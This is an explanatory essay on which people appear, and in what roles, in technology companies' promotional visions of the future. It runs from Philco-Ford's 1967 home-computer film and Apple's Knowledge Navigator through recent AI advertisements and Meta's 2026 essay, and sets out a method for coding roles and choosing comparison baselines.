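# Who is absent from the futures technology companies depict when they promote AI

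## What a corporate vision is and how to tell who is missing from it

A *corporate vision* is a technology company's depiction of the future its products will bring, made to promote those products. It can be an exhibit, a film of people using devices that do not exist yet, an advertisement, a launch demonstration or an essay by the chief executive. Every vision shows or implies people who use the technology, people who gain from it and people whose labour keeps it running. Who those people are matters more when the company says its future is meant for the whole world.

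A recent example is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay signed by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on August 10, 2026. Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal AI agent, a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, tools for starting a business, and free or affordable access to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 34 uses of "everyone" in the essay's 6,542 words (*Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*).

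A reader can picture far fewer people using the technology. Zuckerberg has an agent that helps with prototypes, monitors sleep and exercise, and plans recipes for baking with a daughter. An eight-year-old daughter writes code and makes videos. Researchers at Meta design crystals for augmented reality glasses, Meta's engineers build apps, and scientists work with biological models from Biohub, a research organisation Zuckerberg helped start. The essay also mentions schoolteachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a data centre, but it describes them receiving a $50,000 bonus from the extra tax revenue, not using the technology.

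That is only suggestive, because an essay needs examples and writers tend to choose ones from where they live. Whether anyone is *missing* depends on the essay's purpose, the part each person plays in it, and whom we compare them with.

### What companies make these pictures for

The kinds of corporate vision differ mainly in their audience. An exhibit, such as a pavilion at a world's fair, lets the public walk through a company's idea of the future before there is anything to buy. A *concept video* is a short film of people using products that do not yet exist, which a company makes to show where it is heading. Wong and Mulligan (2016), in *When a Product Is Still Fictional*, point out that these films build demand and help to create a market, let designers try out an idea, and invite outsiders to think of uses. Google released its film for Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, a year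 before a limited number of the public could buy a pair.

Companies sometimes use advertisements to repair their reputations as well as to sell products. In July 2026, a few weeks before the essay, Meta released a film with the same title. Meta planned to run the 45-second film widely ahead of an earnings announcement, according to Communicate Online's *Meta launches new campaign positioning AI as a tool for human connection*. That timing would put it before investors when their opinion of the company mattered. Marketing scholars told Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, that the film's nostalgic footage seemed designed to distract from fears about AI.

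Launch announcements promote a finished product to customers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), which announced the company's personal agent, is full of errands such as booking travel, selling a car for a higher price and turning a saved recipe into a grocery list. Chief executives' essays promote products less directly and make more requests. In the August essay, Zuckerberg asks the US government to keep export controls on chips, avoid slowing American model releases, and make it easier to build power plants and data centres. PPC Land likened one section to a submission to government. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of two earlier essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Barkett (2026) grants that a sceptic could see such writing as a way to support a company's valuation and manage its regulatory risk.

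Scholars explain why this works through the *sociology of expectations*, the study of how statements about future technology change what people do now. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, quotes its central claim from Harro van Lente and co-authors: expectations attract the allies a project needs, such as investors, regulators and users, and they also define roles and create mutual obligations. When a company promises a technology, investors supply money, engineers take jobs there, and officials begin to plan for its arrival. The company can then build more of what it promised, which makes the promise look better founded and attracts more support. Barkett draws the same account from Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. This cycle matters most early on, because a company whose product has no proven use still has to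 keep its investors and can offer them mostly expectations, as Brown and Michael (2003) observe in *A Sociology of Expectations*. Since these allies are responding to the future the company depicts, its choice of whom to include can affect what gets built. This doesn't mean that promises generally come true, since a promise can attract money for years before it fails.

A vision that has spread beyond its makers can be called a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a term Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009 to describe how national science projects express an idea of the nation. Jasanoff's broader 2015 definition, which Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne quote in *Shaping the future*, covers "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that rest on a shared understanding of the social order science and technology can bring about.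 The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* gives IBM and Apple as corporate examples, but does not count one person's vision until others adopt it and start working to realise it. By that standard, Zuckerberg's essay is a corporate vision that could become a sociotechnical imaginary but isn't one yet.

### Sorting people by role

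Counting faces is a poor way to find out who is missing. Meta's July film has plenty of faces. Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* lists a crowd walking, people smiling and a couple dancing, with a glimpse of an AI model's name on a laptop and almost nothing to indicate what anyone does with it. It is more useful to ask what *role* each person has, meaning the part they play in the vision:

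- An *author* decides what the future contains or what the technology is for.
- A *user* chooses or operates the technology for some purpose.
- A *worker* does the labour on which the technology or the scene depends. An accountant running the software at the office is a user; the courier who brings what the software ordered is a worker.
- A *recipient* is someone said to benefit who is not shown choosing, using or shaping the technology. The Louisiana teachers are recipients.
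- *Scenery* is people shown as background or decoration, with no part in the action.

Anyone with none of these roles is *absent*.

Here is an invented advertisement to try this on, for an assistant that runs on a pair of glasses. The company's founder says in voiceover that intelligence will soon belong to all of humanity. A woman in a large kitchen asks the glasses for a dinner menu. A courier hands over the groceries, and six friends eat and laugh. A mother holds a baby outside a rural clinic while the founder says the same technology will catch diseases early. The last shot is a crowded street market in slow motion, with the company's logo over it.

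The coder first lists everyone seen, heard or mentioned in the film, then writes down what each person does. The coder assigns roles only after that, because it is easy to label a smiling person a "user" without checking what they are doing. Finally, the coder lists the people whom the action requires but the film leaves out.

| Person | What they do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Declares what the technology is for | Author |
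| Woman in the kitchen | Asks the glasses for a menu | User |
| Courier | Delivers the groceries | Worker |
| Mother and baby | Stand outside the clinic while the founder describes their benefit | Recipients |
| Market crowd | Walk past | Scenery |
| Clinic nurse, grocery packers, data workers | Nothing; nobody shows or mentions them | Absent |

*Data workers*, including content moderators, are people paid to label, write, rate or filter the material used to train or run AI systems. The nurse is the more interesting omission, because somebody at that clinic has to operate the diagnostic tool. Without a nurse, the shot shows people in the village receiving the technology but nobody there using it.

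How to classify the six friends is a judgement call. They eat a meal that the glasses planned, but nobody claims that the glasses have done anything for them, so they count as scenery. If the founder had said "more time with the people you love", they would count as recipients, even with the same footage. Meta's July film raises a similar problem. Osmonbekov describes people in it using Instagram, WhatsApp and the company's camera glasses, which makes them users of Meta's products, but the footage doesn't show whether they are users of AI, the subject of the campaign. Two coders working separately will disagree on cases like these, so they should agree on rules before they start counting.

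A reader can learn little from a role about the sort of person who holds it. To work that out, Wong and Mulligan borrow a checklist from the study of advertising, which covers people's appearance, emotions and activities, the objects around them, the setting, and the camera's point of view. They took a sizeable New York apartment in Google's film as evidence about income, and the large kitchen in the invented advertisement is the same kind of evidence. For written visions, linguists have a comparable tool in Theo van Leeuwen's categories for how texts represent the participants in an activity. *Van Leeuwen's Social Actors Network* turns those categories into search queries that can run over large collections of text.

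### Compared with whom

A group is under-represented only relative to something. The *baseline* is the group with which one compares the people depicted, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Take the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{a group's share of the people depicted}}{\text{the group's share of the baseline}}$$

so that a value above 1 means the group is over-represented and a value below 1 means it is under-represented. Suppose the glasses company runs a longer campaign with 20 users in it. Fourteen are office professionals (70%) and one works in a call centre (5%). All the shares in this table are invented.

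| Baseline | Office professionals' share | R | Call-centre staff's share | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's adults | 10% | 7.0 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Buyers of the glasses | 80% | 0.9 | 2% | 2.5 |
| Workers whose jobs the product changes | 35% | 2.0 | 40% | 0.125 |

Call-centre staff are the most over-represented group in the campaign when compared with the world's adults, but they have only an eighth of the places their numbers would give them when compared with the affected workforce. The same change of comparison group takes office professionals from sevenfold over-representation to slight under-representation. The counts are also so small that one more actor playing a call-centre worker would double every figure in the last column.

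Anyone can therefore reach the verdict they want about a company by choosing which population to compare with the people it depicts. The usual defence chooses potential buyers, on the grounds that an advertisement is aimed at them, has less than a minute to persuade them, and forecasts nothing. By this reasoning, a film for hiking boots wrongs nobody by leaving out people who do not hike. Wong and Mulligan lend the defence some support, since they treat a concept video as representing one possible future among many and explicitly not as a prediction.

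The defence is right for most advertising, but it fails when the company has claimed more, because the baseline should follow from the claim. If a company says that its glasses suit busy professionals, the baseline is busy professionals, but if it promises something to "all of humanity", one may test the promise against humanity. In the post he published with the July film, Zuckerberg wrote of "making sure the benefits of technology are distributed to everyone" (quoted in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). "Distributed to everyone" is harder than "for everyone" to read as merely "open to anyone who wants it", because it describes where the benefits end up.

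The argument that corporate visions aren't forecasts is even weaker for essays. PPC Land counted 95 uses of "will" in Zuckerberg's essay, about twice as many as 13 hedging words combined, including "may", "could" and "likely". An essay of that length also has room to include another person, while a 45-second film may not.

Meta describes its agent Muse as built "for billions of people worldwide", but at launch was rolling it out in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. A launch film showing only Americans would have represented the first customers well but left out everyone else. The world's population is the relevant comparison because Meta announced the product as one for people worldwide.

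To test a company's promise to humanity, it is enough to ask whether people outside the likely buyers do more than appear in the background, and whether the company explains how the benefits will reach them. The company doesn't have to depict everyone or show each group in exact proportion. Zuckerberg's essay deserves some credit for explaining how people would benefit. It commits Meta to free versions of its AI that billions of people can reach, and to an auction that is supposed to keep the price of extra computing power as low as possible.

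### What a missing person does not prove

People who leave a group out of their vision may still care about that group, as an Amsterdam project from the 1990s suggests. De Digitale Stad, the Digital City, opened in January 1994 to give the public free access to the internet and e-mail. Its founders arranged the menus like a town, with a post office for e-mail and a railway station leading to the wider internet. Rommes (2000), in *Gendered User-Representations*, found in the planning documents that the founders meant "everybody" to take part, including people who could not use a computer, but only 9% of the users in the first year were women.

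Rommes attributes this to designers' tendency to take themselves as the typical user, often without noticing. Six men and one woman, most of them hackers, built the second version of the interface for people with their own skills. The explanation is plausible but does not account for the 9%, which comes from the first version, designed by a more mixed team. Still, the case is strong evidence that designers can sincerely want to include everyone while having a very narrow idea of the user. AcaWiki's *Configuring the User as Everybody* summarises a later comparison of the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that ran on a television and a telephone line. New Topia's makers also wanted to appeal to everyone, but they attracted mostly young single men.

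The Digital City also shows that people named in a vision will not necessarily be served by it. Its founders included computer novices in their plans and then stopped designing for them. Analyzing the picture cannot establish how audiences respond to it, a limit that Barkett acknowledges for essays. A viewer may ignore the market crowd, resent it, or feel included.

A technology can reach people whom no advertisement depicted, so judging outcomes requires other evidence. Economists use two measures of how far a technology has spread. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *Penetration* is how intensively people there use it after that. A country can have a short lag and low penetration, with a few early users in the capital and hardly any elsewhere. People also need *complementary inputs* before a technology helps them,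 such as electricity, a device, schooling, clinics or credit. Hardware was the missing input in Amsterdam, where the graphical version of the Digital City required at least a 386 computer, a colour monitor and a fast modem. The women who used the service generally had older machines and slower connections than the men.

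## The users in concept videos from 1967 to 2015

In 1967 Philco-Ford, an appliance maker that Ford had bought six years earlier, made a short film called *1999 A.D.* about a family living in its "house of tomorrow". The father, mother and son all use the home computer, but the film looks less inclusive when one considers what each of them uses it for.

The main studies of films like this are close readings, in which scholars interpret a few films scene by scene. They can show how a particular company pictured its users, but not how common that picture was, because they don't count users across a sample. There are enough films for such a count. mprove's *HCI Vision Videos* (2008), an online collection, lists more than twenty company films from 1987 to 2014, and it doesn't include Google's film for Glass.

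### A family and its all-around servant

Michael Shore, the father in *1999 A.D.*, is an astrophysicist working on colonising Mars. His wife Karen is a "part-time homemaker" who spends the rest of her time at a pottery wheel. Eight-year-old James goes to school two mornings a week and otherwise learns from machines at home. The narrator introduces the computer as the family's secretary, librarian, banker, teacher, medical technician, bridge partner and "all-around servant", according to Open Culture's *Watch a Short 1967 Film That Imagines How We’d Live in 1999* (2019).

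The lunch scene shows most clearly who serves whom. The Public Domain Review's *Too Computerised?* recounts that Michael wants a cheeseburger and Karen enters the request at her kitchen console, but the computer finds that it exceeds his calories for the day, so he gets cold roast beef. The refrigerator feeds frozen portions into a microwave oven. Karen then puts the food on plates and draws the drinks from dispensers, which Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2014) describes as her only job. In a 1967 article included in Gizmodo's *Computer May Rule Household in 1999 A.D. (1967)*, a *Fresno Bee* reviewer joked that the "nagging wife" would soon be obsolete and the computer would be the new head of the household. But Karen is still responsible for lunch, even though the machine counts the calories and cooks.

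The film divides money tasks in the same way, with Karen shopping by steering cameras inside stores and Michael handling the bills and tax forms. Snopes' *Year 1999 A.D* (2007) criticised the film for anticipating changes in technology but not in society. That is fair, although Karen gains time for pottery, and Michael is the one who has to follow the computer's exercise programme. The same criticism applies to another future house of the period, described in Scientific American's *What the 1960s Got Right—and Wrong—about Today's Tech*, in which a housewife puts on her apron and exclaims at the thought of making dinner there.

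With the computer doing the jobs the narrator lists, the family no longer needs to deal with the people who used to do them. None of these accounts of the film mentions a librarian, a bank clerk or anyone stocking the shelves that Karen's cameras scan. The kitchen belongs to an astrophysicist whose house on the Californian coast has a pool room and a home laboratory, though the Fresno reviewer called it "a typical American kitchen".

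### A professor for an audience of professors

Outsiders usually have to guess why a company chose a particular user, but the makers of Apple's *Knowledge Navigator* (1987) have explained much of their choice. In the five-minute film, a professor comes to work, checks messages, does some research and makes a video call to a colleague in Brazil. A talking software agent helps. It appears on screen as a figure in a bow tie, a touch that Center Centre's *Knowledge Navigator Deconstructed* describes as a little overacted.

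Apple made the Knowledge Navigator film for a speech that its chief executive, John Sculley, was due to give in October 1987 at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education. Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's marketing to universities, recalls in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that many influential university customers were complaining that Apple had no vision for its future products. They had also been getting previews from NeXT, the company Steve Jobs started after leaving Apple. Colligan paid for the film from the higher-education marketing budget. The team chose an example from higher education, and a professor was the obvious user to show that audience.

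The film's team chose the technologies before the person who would use them. Dubberly Design Office (2007), the firm of the film's creative director, Hugh Dubberly, says the team first listed technologies to illustrate, such as shared simulations, hypertext and intelligent agents. Apple's management approved that list separately from the script. The team had about six weeks and $60,000, and shot everything in one day. Even the servant began as a way to solve a storytelling problem. Without an agent to talk to, the professor would have sat in silence "pointing mysteriously at a screen".

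Colligan and Dubberly wrote these accounts at least twenty years after the event, and they differ on some points. Colligan traces the Navigator to the last chapter of Sculley's memoir, whereas Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, says Sculley proposed the name after the team had finished the video. They agree on the deadline and the audience, which explain why the user in the video is a professor.

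Apple showed the film again in January 1988 at Macworld, a trade show. The executive who was supposed to present the company's new product strategy there wasn't ready, so Sculley repeated the Educom speech. The team made the live demonstrations less academic and improved the film's screen graphics, but kept the professor. Most of the journalists were seeing the film for the first time, and they hailed it as Apple's new vision, but Colligan says it had nothing to do with the company's product strategy.

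Apple chose a professor as the user for one audience and then showed the same user to a much larger one, which changed the fair baseline from universities to anybody who might own a computer. This doesn't suggest that anyone at Apple thought computers were mainly for professors. The film was influential. Apple made at least half a dozen sequels, with titles such as *High School 2000* and *Healthcare 2008*, and several other companies made similar films.

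### Everyone on the network

AT&T's "You Will" commercials probably reached the widest audience of any corporate vision of the period, because they ran on prime-time television in 1993 and 1994 (Time, *Our Fabulous Future*, 2012). Each one showed people using future gadgets, such as a tablet that could send a fax from the beach, and promised that AT&T would provide them.

In one of the videos, a woman of colour arrives at a hospital in a wheelchair, apparently about to give birth. Her medical history is on a card, but her male partner hands it to a male doctor, which makes the men the users and the woman a recipient. Ellcessor (2015), in *It's You*, reads this as a sign that the technology will give more power to some people than to others.

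This is weak evidence by itself. A woman in labour has good reasons to let someone else deal with her records, and a wheelchair in a maternity ward has little to do with disability. Ellcessor's reading would be much stronger if many of the campaign's scenes followed the same pattern, but someone would have to count them to establish that.

A television infomercial from the mid-1990s, *The Information Superhighway & You*, is a counterexample. Utne Reader's *Promises, Promises* describes an elderly woman in a wheelchair who talks in it about finding friendship and romance online, then speculates about the future of interactive media. An AT&T spokesperson then recommends deregulating the telephone industry as the way to bring about that future. The woman uses the technology for her own purposes and is one of the few disabled older people in these films with something to say about the future,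 but her appearance also helped a telephone company make its case to the public.

MCI, a rival telephone company, went further in 1997 with a commercial called "Anthem". It advertised the existing internet, so it wasn't a concept video, but it made a large claim about the society the internet would produce. MCI told viewers that there was no race, gender or age on the internet. It also said there were "no infirmities", while showing a young person using sign language.

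The claim is defensible, because people online in 1997 communicated mostly by typing and usually couldn't see each other, so somebody used to being dismissed on sight might get a hearing. In *Future Texts*, Alondra Nelson (2002) called the idea that technology would eliminate distinctions of race and gender perhaps "the founding fiction of the digital age". She objected that it treats race, and blackness in particular, as a liability that progress will remove. It also assumes that everyone could put their identity aside if they wished, when people's bodies affect how others treat them and what they have access to. Unequal access to technology comes from economic inequalities that are older than the internet, and going online doesn't remove them.

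Nelson found the same assumption in talk of a "digital divide". She accepted that gaps in access were real, but thought the phrase too easily reinforced an old belief that black people could not keep up with technology. She countered that belief by citing people such as the inventor Garrett Morgan, who designed a traffic signal, and John Henry Thompson, who created the Lingo programming language.

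Adding more people of colour to "Anthem" wouldn't answer this criticism. Drawing on Lisa Nakamura's work, Nelson argued that technology advertisers of the time needed images of people of colour as a backdrop for announcing that race no longer mattered. Her essay is theoretical and contains no evidence of how viewers interpreted the commercial.

The young person signing in MCI's ad barely has a role, because viewers see the person but learn nothing about what he or she would do online. Ellcessor notes that MCI gave no hint of how it would make the technology usable for people unlike the user it had in mind. Later advertisers did not steadily include a wider range of people. Yahoo's 2009 commercial "It's You" showed people of many ages and ethnicities, but Ellcessor found no sign of disability in it.

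### People "like us"

By 2000 companies were promoting *ubiquitous computing*, the idea of spreading computers through everyday surroundings until people stop noticing them. Hewlett-Packard's CoolTown video of that year shows a child learning from a watch-like device at home and wireless sensors helping in a medical emergency. Kinsley (2010), in *Representing 'things to come'*, analysed it alongside a series of "future vision" films that Microsoft made between 2004 and 2009. He observed that such films show "(Western) people 'like us'" using the technology in familiar surroundings, so that using it seems normal.

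Kinsley was mainly interested in how the films affect viewers physically. Microsoft's camera stays close to hands as they slide across a surface or gesture in the air. Viewers know what touching a screen feels like, so they can half feel themselves using a device that nobody has built. Recognisable people and rooms make this easier. If Kinsley is right, companies have a practical reason to cast people who resemble their expected audience, whatever they think about who deserves the technology.

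"Us" therefore means different people depending on who is watching. Stephen Elop, a Microsoft executive, showed the 2009 film at a business conference. In it, a man at his office window sweeps away project drawings with a gesture, then sits down and rearranges information with his fingers. Kinsley describes the people in this world as relaxed and confident, and their lives as effortless.

Kinsley made the remark about Western people in passing, and he didn't count characters or interview viewers. He built his argument from theories of bodily feeling, and he accepts that viewers bring their own backgrounds and may not respond as a company hopes. He quotes Ian Sands, Microsoft's director of envisioning, who said his team looked for problems and then for technologies to address them. That method could lead the team to depict people with problems very unlike an office worker's, and the series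 did include films on manufacturing and personal healthcare.

Time described the 2009 film and others like it as "good-looking, prosperous young people using elegant-looking gadgets". Two films in the same article have female leads. Nokia's *Mixed Reality* (2009) stars a woman who wears augmented reality glasses, which overlay information on what she sees, and *A Day Made of Glass 2* (2012), from the glass manufacturer Corning, is largely about a schoolgirl. Time still thought the Nokia, Corning and Microsoft films could be spliced into a single movie that would more or less make sense. In this small group of films, the leads differ more in sex and age than in how comfortably they live. The only Peruvian in Microsoft's 1994 film about Seattle, which has a teenage protagonist and a plot about forged art, is a murdered sailor.

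The videos are as selective in their settings as in their casts. In *Yesterday's tomorrows*, Bell and Dourish (2006) argued that a shared vision of the future unites ubiquitous computing as a research field, whereas most areas of computer science build on past results. They contrasted that vision with two others, from Singapore and Korea, and proposed studying a "ubicomp of the present". In a passage quoted in Experientia's *Ubiquitous computing is messy*, they stressed how widely societies differ, culturally and legally, over what technology is for. In the later *Divining a Digital Future*, Dourish and Bell called the vision a mythology, meaning a story that drives people's work, whether or not it is true.

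This helps to explain some of the absences. When every device in a film works with every other, nobody needs to repair a connection or work around a gap in coverage, so the people who do those things do not appear. Wong and Mulligan cite a related point from Dourish and Bell, that Mark Weiser, the researcher who set out the vision of ubiquitous computing in 1991, imagined new devices but kept the office and its familiar social norms at the centre. In a short notice, the education writer Stephen Downes called the larger argument interesting but doubted that it could be sustained.

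### One man's glasses

Google's film for Glass, *One Day* (2012), is shown from the point of view of one user, a young white man in New York. He checks the weather, meets a friend at a food truck, takes photographs, goes shopping and shares the sunset with his girlfriend by video, but he never does any work. Wong and Mulligan stress that nobody else in the film wears the device, and that the people around him may not be able to tell whether its camera is on.

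The passers-by serve as scenery, but the product could record them, so they have a stake in it that the market crowd in an ordinary advertisement doesn't. The viewer sees the street only as the wearer does, which hides that stake.

Wong and Mulligan coded the themes in 137 articles about Google Glass, published by the *New York Times*, Forbes.com and Wired.com in the year before the first public sales. Writers who imagined wearing Glass tended to describe new abilities, while those who imagined being near a wearer described surveillance. One writer objected to the main character in Google's concept video, a "New York hipster" who goes to buy a book on playing the ukulele. In a parody by Tom Scott, the wearer bumps into things, advertisements appear at bad moments, and the police access the data without consent. Some bars banned Glass before it went on sale.

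Public discussion thus brought back the bystanders whom Google had left out of its story, but only briefly. Wong and Mulligan call writing *speculative* if it treats the company's future as one of several and *anticipatory* if it assumes that future will arrive. They found more anticipatory articles as the release approached and writers turned to the apps that developers might build.

Microsoft's 2015 film for HoloLens, a headset that overlays three-dimensional images on a room, shows several users. Women take part in three of the seven scenes that Wong and Mulligan list. One designs a motorcycle part, another discusses architecture over a video call, and a third mends a pipe while a man draws instructions into her field of view. Wong and Mulligan read the pipe scene as a stereotype in which a man helps a woman with a repair. One could also point out that she does the plumbing herself. The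 users differ little in class, since all have luxurious offices or spacious family homes.

The press objected far less to HoloLens than to Google Glass. Wong and Mulligan attribute this partly to the film, which shows users from the outside, lets viewers see who is wearing a headset, and gives no single person all the power. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the casting. Microsoft was promoting an indoor device that people would wear for a few hours. Google had recently paid penalties over privacy, while reporters saw Microsoft as an underdog that made software and hardware and had little interest in personal data. Wong and Mulligan also had only 33 articles on HoloLens, from about five months.

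### Where the housework went

Karen Shore put food on plates, but nobody cooks, washes up or does laundry in the scenes that Wong and Mulligan describe from the 2012 and 2015 videos. One HoloLens scene is set in a kitchen, where a man looks at maps and weather reports. The closest things to housework are the work on the pipe and a father turning his son's drawing into a digital model.

Anne-Jorunn Berg argued in a chapter of *Bringing technology home* (1994) that the designers of the smart house, a home with computer-controlled appliances, had planned it without housework in mind. Her criticism applies better to the Glass and HoloLens films than to *1999 A.D.*, whose makers thought hard about housework. They automated lunch and imagined closets that cleaned the clothes, but still left a woman in charge of the kitchen.

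The Conversation's *Smart homes promise to end the wife drought* suggests an explanation. Manufacturers sold vacuum cleaners, irons and refrigerators as ways to free up women's time, but the article argues that companies subtly aim the smart home at giving men more leisure. The device replaces a "1950s-style wife", so men don't have to do more at home. The comparison fits Philco-Ford's "all-around servant" well, but it fits Apple's bow-tied agent less closely.

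The pattern can appear even without a company's involvement. For *Visions, Values, and Videos*, Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues (2020) made two cartoons about food in the home of the future to prompt discussion among 28 members of the public. In the version about convenience, Paul watches television while a robot cooks his dinner. In the version about an active life, Paula cycles to a collection point for her groceries, scans them into the system and cooks. The researchers wanted to contrast two kinds of technology, but in their cartoons only the woman does chores.

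*Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* compared the chipmaker Intel's vision of the smart home with the experiences of 31 Australian households that had adopted the technology early. People reported small conveniences and energy savings, and many enjoyed playing with the devices. But the study also found more "digital housekeeping", the work of setting up the technology and keeping it running.

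## The people in AI advertisements and product launches

Nobody seems to have counted the users in concept videos, but researchers have counted the promises in advertisements for AI products. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) studied 53 videos to find out how companies build excitement about *generative AI*, software that produces text, images, video or code on request. Their results also show how often these companies claim to serve everyone, which helps to set a fair baseline for judging who is absent.

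### What 53 videos promise

Zhu and colleagues picked 34 AI products relevant to designers and other creative workers from existing lists, then dropped five that had no user interface or served mainly professional developers. For the remaining 29, they chose launch films, trailers and general introductions, usually from the maker's official YouTube channel, using view counts as a guide. They left out tutorials and influencers' advertisements. The videos date from August 2022 to July 2024 and promote products including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Adobe's image generator Firefly and Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant.

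Zhu divided the videos into 248 segments and labelled what each one claimed, what evidence it offered and how it presented the product. After Zhu had worked through 20 videos, the team merged the first labels into a shorter list of 53 codes, which Zhu applied to the rest. The team agreed on the categories by discussion. The counts therefore depend more on one person's judgement than they would if two people had coded everything separately.

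| Pattern | Videos (of 53) | What the advertisement does |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Hides how the product works, exaggerates its performance, leaves out risks or presents it as magic |
| Democratise AI | 23 | Promises to open AI to everyone, extend people's abilities or free workers from dull tasks |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Announces a new era or promotes unfinished features |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Gives the product human traits, for example by calling it a companion |
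| AI washing | 11 | Trades on the AI label, for example by likening a product to ChatGPT |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggests that people without AI will fall behind |

Zhu and colleagues put 50 of the 53 videos under "Mystify AI," but this count is weaker evidence of deception than the pattern's name suggests. A video falls into the category if it makes no disclosure about safety or compliance with regulations, and 45 make none. A short film for a drawing tool has little reason to discuss regulation. The other eight videos include such a claim, such as the AI Pin's notice that it is not for medical use. Five of those eight were still put in the category for other reasons, for instance because they described features as magic.

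"Democratise AI", which is more relevant here, combines three claims, and the published codebook lists the videos that make each one. Fifteen videos promise to extend the user's abilities, as in Adobe's "Anything you can dream up, you can create." Seven come under "Universal Accessibility", the claim that anyone can use AI regardless of skill or background, though one is included only because it offers to help programmers with unfamiliar languages. Four promise to "Liberate Workers" from mundane tasks. Because some videos make more than one claim, the total is 23 distinct videos.

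Only about one video in eight is presented as being for everyone. For most of the others, it is fair to compare the people shown with the creative professionals who might buy the product.

Anthropic's video for the Claude phone app is one of the exceptions. The part that Zhu and colleagues quote names architects, lawyers, economists, crafters, scientists and musicians, and then widens to "All of us, for everyone." Most of those occupations usually require a degree, and the list includes no lorry drivers or childcare workers. An OpenAI video in the same category has a better claim to inclusiveness. It shows Be My Eyes, an app that used GPT-4 to describe what is in front of a blind person's camera. Disabled people use the technology for a purpose of their own in this video, whereas the young person signing in MCI's 1997 commercial had nothing to do.

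The workers in the "Liberate Workers" videos are users too. Microsoft's advertisement for its Copilot assistant depicts somebody attending three meetings at once and turning 150 pages into a five-minute presentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, promises programmers that they will "rediscover the joy and creativity of coding". Both promotions imply that workers keep their jobs and lose only the boring parts. But Copilot could take over most of the work of a junior employee whose job is to summarise those 150 pages. Zhu and colleagues observed that the videos seldom mention job losses, inequality or environmental harm, but did not give a count.

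They also object that companies equate giving people the tool with giving them its benefits. They draw on work by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors that separates *democratising use*, which lets more people operate AI, from *democratising benefits*, which spreads the results, including those that specialists produce. A patient can benefit from a hospital's diagnostic software without using it, while an illustrator with free access to an image generator can still earn less because clients have it too. A vision that shows many users is therefore not necessarily fairer than one that shows many recipients, as long as the company explains how the recipients will get what it promises them.

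The study covers English-language marketing, mostly for Western products, and excludes tools for fields such as healthcare and finance, whose users might look quite different. Zhu and colleagues did not examine race, gender or class. They mention a few characters, such as a woman who meets a product deadline and wins a promotion, but chose those examples to illustrate persuasive techniques.

### Who uses AI at the Super Bowl

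Creative software has a limited market, but the companies behind the best-known AI models also advertise during the Super Bowl. A 30-second ad at the February 2026 game cost about $8 million on average, according to *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl* (Jungco, 2026). Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* (2026) counted 16 technology companies among the national advertisers that had released or teased their ads by three days before the game. A company that pays this much to reach the American public can't easily claim it was addressing only enthusiasts, so the American public is a reasonable baseline for comparison.

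Google's advertisement "New Home" is about a mother and her young son, Ben, who are moving house. They upload photographs of the empty rooms and ask Gemini to fill them (Chow, 2026, *Watch our new Gemini ad ahead of football's biggest weekend*). According to MediaPost's *Gemini Stars In Google AI's Latest Super Bowl Ad*, the mother also uses a picture of Ben's current room to show him where his bed, his toys and the dog's bed will go, and refuses him a trampoline. As a user, she has more authority than Karen Shore had over lunch in 1967, but a woman is again arranging the home.

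The year before, Google's "Dream Job" featured a father who uses Gemini to rehearse for a job interview. He learns to present raising his daughter as experience of "working long hours with a small team", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google's Emotional Super Bowl Ad*. Concept videos mostly left out domestic work, but this advertisement shows that a man has been doing it and treats it as skilled. Google also ran local spots in 2025 about 50 small businesses across the United States, which it describes in *50 states, 50 stories*. This campaign probably includes the widest range of occupations of those discussed here, although all the businesses are in one country.

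OpenAI's first Super Bowl film, in 2025, showed almost no individual people. *Inside OpenAI's $14 million Super Bowl debut* describes animated dots forming fire, the wheel, DNA and space exploration, followed by ChatGPT drafting a business plan and teaching a language. The implied protagonist is the human species, which suggests that AI belongs to everyone, but the film has too small a cast for viewers to check that claim against the people shown.

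OpenAI's 2026 film has a young coder as its protagonist. STALKR's *OpenAI Empowers Us To Build* (2026), by a firm that licensed material for the film, says it follows the coder's life, with influences such as Isaac Asimov and Einstein, entirely from the coder's point of view. Jungco describes hands sketching, writing, designing and guiding robotic arms, before the line "You Can Just Build Things" and a reference to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, said the company had filmed real users and that "people are actually the heroes". A coder is a sensible choice for advertising Codex, but the "you" in the slogan is addressed to every viewer, and the film represents it with somebody who could already build things.

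Anthropic's in-game spot is a joke about a competitor. A man who is exercising asks a chatbot, played by a human actor, for help getting a six-pack and gets an advertisement instead (Fortune, 2026). The man uses the kind of product Anthropic wants viewers to avoid, and the campaign promises that Claude will stay free of advertising. OpenAI had said it would put advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the campaign dishonest and said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

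Altman had a business to defend, and Anthropic also offers a free version of Claude. He still identified someone the joke leaves out, the person who would rather see advertisements than pay for a subscription. Advertising is one way to fund service for users who don't pay, so the argument is partly about who gets how much AI.

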